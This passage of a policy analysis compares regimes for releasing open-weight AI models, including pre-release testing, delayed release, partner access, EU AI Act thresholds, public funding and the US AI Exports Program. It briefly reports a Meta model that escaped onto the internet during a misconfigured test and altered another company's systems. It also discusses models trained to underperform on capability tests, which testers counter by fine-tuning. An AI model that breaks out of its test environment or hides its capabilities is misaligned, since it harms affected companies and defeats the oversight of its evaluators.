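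| Delayed release | The developer, unless a law sets the date | Usually none | Weeks to months | Lost time and hosting costs | Early users report problems |
| Approved partners only | The developer or a government | None | No fixed end | Low for the developer, but outsiders get nothing | Partners may negotiate terms |
| EU AI Act | Nobody in advance | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Notice within two weeks | Low below the threshold | Outside groups helped to draft the code of practice |

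### Notice without a right of refusal

Under the lightest arrangement, a developer tells the government about a release and then goes ahead, as American authors of encryption software have done since 2000. A notice for weights could contain test results, the planned release date and a hash of the file, and a graduate student could send one in an afternoon.

The value of notifying officials about a release depends on when the notice arrives. If it arrives on the day of release, they learn little more than they could read on Hugging Face. With 30 days' warning, CAISI could run its own tests and tell software makers and hospitals what to prepare for. But officials could also use that time to exercise their other powers, such as by sending a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. China's promised automatic licence raises the same concern.

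### Mandatory testing for open and closed models

In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests for hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, makes a similar case. It would use training volume and capability to define which models are covered, and would continue the evaluations after release. In 2024 the NTIA had already advised the government to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

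The Trump administration instead chose a voluntary review in August 2026 and excluded open-weight models from it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objected that a binding regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but Congress could still require testing by law and let CAISI change the tests as models improve.

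Exempting open-weight models from review also lets a developer avoid review by publishing its model's weights. An outside testing company misconfigured a test, which let a Meta model get onto the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an interface. It plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that there is no reason to test 1.2 less rigorously than 1.1. Meta could switch off 1.1 after an accident but could not recall 1.2 once its weights were published, so the open model arguably needs the stricter test.

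A government can require a model to be tested before release without having the power to block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that gives CAISI this role. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so CAISI's capacity limits how many models are tested before release. Suppose CAISI can test three models at once and each test takes a month, so it completes 36 a year. If developers submit 50, they can release the other 14 without a finished test. Without the deadline, those 14 would have to wait, and a staff shortage would in effect ban their release even though nobody had decided to.

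The framework assumes that private companies will do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government testing service could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also thinks the framework's other duties depend on making developers liable for severe harm. Liability works less well for open weights, because a victim may be unable to show which copy an attacker used or who had modified it.

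Some proposals would require repeated tests. Axios reported that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have independent testers check models for catastrophic risks every six months and publish their findings, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. If a model's weights are already public, a later test can serve only as a warning.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Without an agreement, American testers can examine most Chinese models only after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

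### Delayed release

One option is to delay an open release while closed models are ahead, and use that time to protect people before anyone can download the same abilities. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but accepts that the risks are much better understood behind the frontier than at it. According to the AI education company SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed widening access in stages, from a monitored interface to full weights, as the evidence allows.

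Suppose that in January a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer gives vetted defenders hosted access immediately and plans to publish the weights in July. The defenders need a month to find the flaws, and software makers need two more months to fix them. Each month after that, half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the fix.

| Date | Event | Machines still vulnerable |
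|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Vetted defenders get hosted access | 100% |
| 1 February | They report the flaws to software makers | 100% |
| 1 April | The makers publish updates | 100% |
| 1 May | Half the machines have updated | 50% |
| 1 June | Half of the rest have updated | 25% |
| 1 July | The developer publishes the weights | 12.5% |

For a delay of *m* months, where *m* is at least 3, the share still vulnerable on publication day is

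0.5^(m − 3)

A three-month delay leaves every machine exposed, and a six-month delay reduces that to one in eight. Under these assumptions, Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have ended before defenders had finished looking for flaws.

The delay loses much of its value if someone else publishes an equally capable model first. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If a rival's weights came out on 1 May, half the machines would still be vulnerable, and holding back the original model until July would achieve little. Attackers can also compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, so updates put users who install them late at risk.

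A company can usually afford to host a model for defenders for six months, but a university might need a cloud provider to donate the hosting. If a government imposed the delay, officials could extend it indefinitely unless publication became lawful automatically when the period ended.

### Access for approved partners only

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, under its Project Glasswing programme. The Commerce Department took a similar approach in June when it exempted "trusted partners" from its order on Mythos 5.

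Partner lists work best for large organisations that know in advance what they need. Hugging Face did not know it needed help with attack code until an intruder had broken in. A small hospital or a university department is even less likely to have applied for access beforehand. Partners also lack the power to change the rules, which members of Ostrom's lasting commons had, because the developer or the government can remove partners from the list.

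*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "selective openness" to keep safe open release possible. Partner access serves that aim only if a date or a published test can end it. Without either, the model is closed to everyone except a few customers.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It waives this duty if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

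Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence does not require a separate commercial agreement for any use. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 therefore probably do not qualify, whereas models under the MIT licence meet this condition.

Even a model under a suitable licence loses the exemption if it falls into the systemic-risk class, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus, a Swiss public model released in September 2025, stays below that line. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained its larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

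6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same model would have crossed the threshold if its developers had trained it on 24 trillion tokens. They would then have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk, but the Commission would have decided whether to accept that argument.

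These duties were designed mainly for hosted models, and some fit open weights poorly. A university can test its model before release, but it cannot see incidents on private copies, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. But outsiders had more influence here than under the other arrangements, because academics and civil-society groups helped draft the code of practice that explains how to comply.

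### How developers can avoid a threshold

All of these arrangements need a rule for deciding which models they cover.

| Threshold | Where it appears | How a developer could avoid it | What it may cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act; Chinese draft | Stop just below the limit, or distil a stronger model | A large model with no dangerous skills |
| Size | Chinese draft | Publish at 1.9 trillion parameters, or release some experts as a separate file | A model with many idle parameters |
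| Rank | Chinese draft | Publish before anyone has ranked the model | A small model that happens to be popular |
| Measured capability | Proposals for mandatory testing | Train the model to do badly on the test | Little, if the test is good |

Compute thresholds help small developers because they can work out before training whether a rule will apply. But a model's training compute may not reflect ability it gained from another model. Suppose a company trains a private model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distils it into an open one with 8 × 10²⁴. The open model may inherit much of the private model's skill, but it falls below the European threshold because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the private model.

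Compute is also a poor indicator of purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because they do not pose the same threat as other uses of the chips.

A model's rank also depends on other companies, so a model in tenth place becomes unrestricted when a competitor overtakes it, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

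Capability tests come closest to measuring a model's danger. A developer could train a model to fail them, but testers can look for hidden skills by fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Because these tests are expensive, it is probably best for officials to require them only for models above a compute threshold, then use the results to decide how to treat those models. Officials would have to lower the threshold as training methods improved, or capable models trained with less compute would go untested.

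### Does licensing favour incumbents?

Opponents of licensing argue that it protects the companies that can most easily afford it. If testing cost $1 million, it would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $200 million model but 50 per cent to the cost of a $2 million university model. Large companies also have the staff to advise officials on the tests and may steer them towards methods the companies already use.

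Exempting weaker models answers most of this objection. Amodei supports industry proposals that would fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so the university in the example would pay nothing. Regulators can similarly protect people who adapt a strong model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than a hospital would use for fine-tuning.

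A start-up would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders, though a government could reduce that problem by paying for the tests. The exemption also doesn't help users who need a strong model. A university may publish its own weak model freely, but if officials refuse a release like K3, the university loses access to a model it could never have trained.

Established companies are also divided. The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they reduce AI costs across industry, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

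### Paying for open models

Public funding can give universities and small companies models to build on without governments having to decide what others may publish. It also makes the next model depend on whoever funds it.

The Swiss federal government pays for Apertus through its universities and supercomputing centre. The developers released the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data under Apache 2.0. Other people could therefore continue the work if parliament cut the budget, but they would need a supercomputer. Users can report faults and suggest improvements but have no vote on the next version. Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models when it came out.

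American research programmes mix public and private money. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to open models from Ai2, the non-profit that develops OLMo. A year later, the Department of Energy (2026) launched a series of open-weight models for science as part of its Genesis Mission. The company Arcee is developing the first model with the department. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says that the company has secured the computing power and will train the model itself. The project therefore depends on Arcee's finances as well as the department's support. Another company, Reflection AI, will supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

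Outside scientists can contribute to Genesis-Science-1. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Department of Energy plans to invite contributions about every three months. This comes closer to Ostrom's idea that people who use a resource also help maintain it. But the first deadline, for pre-training, came one week after the announcement, so it favoured groups that already had something ready. Argonne National Laboratory lists the weights, a technical report and some public tools and demonstrations for release, but not the training data, so outsiders may find the model harder to rebuild than Apertus.

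Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, pools research, data, testing and computing power to develop open frontier models. Its members include Mistral AI, Perplexity, the Indian company Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Shivam. Members have some influence over the models, but people who only download them do not. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a more durable motive than generosity, though the company could end its support if the models stopped helping sales.

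Two proposals aim to get the leading closed developers to release open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests an antitrust exemption for companies that want to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who build on American models could then plan around future releases, which are now voluntary and irregular. A company could still keep its models closed by giving up the exemption. *Position* (2025) goes further and would require frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. Researchers would get more to study, while the companies would bear the cost and keep their strongest weights private.

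### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes selected AI systems abroad. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American commercial diplomats present the packages from a "menu", and approved groups get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

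The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) generally requires a model's owner to be at least 51 per cent American-owned and controlled. If the model is open-weight, an American company can meet this requirement instead of the owner by deploying, integrating, fine-tuning, securing and supporting the model. A package could include Apertus if an American company did that work. Mistral Large 4 could also qualify, although its licence would require a host to make a commercial agreement with Mistral. A closed French model could normally be included only as an exceptional "national champion" in a package for France.

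No package may include an open-weight model developed by a company from China or another "country of concern", even if an American company runs it. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether this rule covers American models built on Chinese weights. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese weights.

The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages advance the national interest, after consulting other departments. The call rules out a fixed scoring formula, so applicants cannot calculate in advance whether they will succeed. A refusal does not stop a company from publishing or exporting its model. The department aimed to check an application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so a group that applied on the last day, 30 June, could have expected an answer by about 19 September. The Free Press Journal's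 *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that the department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, out of 78 applications, and that only 19 companies lead them.

A university or small developer would have found it hard to lead one of these groups, because a leader needs international experience and the capacity to manage delivery in several countries, but it could still join as a member. Since 30 November, groups have also been able to apply for single deals without offering the full package.

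The companies pay to develop the models, while the government supplies diplomatic help and may arrange finance. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. That risk is greatest for large companies that already sell abroad. Government help would probably make more difference to an open-weight developer without a foreign sales force, but it would need partners to get onto the programme's list of packages. The Department of Commerce (2025) invited public comments before it set the terms, so future users could give their views, but they have no part in choosing the packages.
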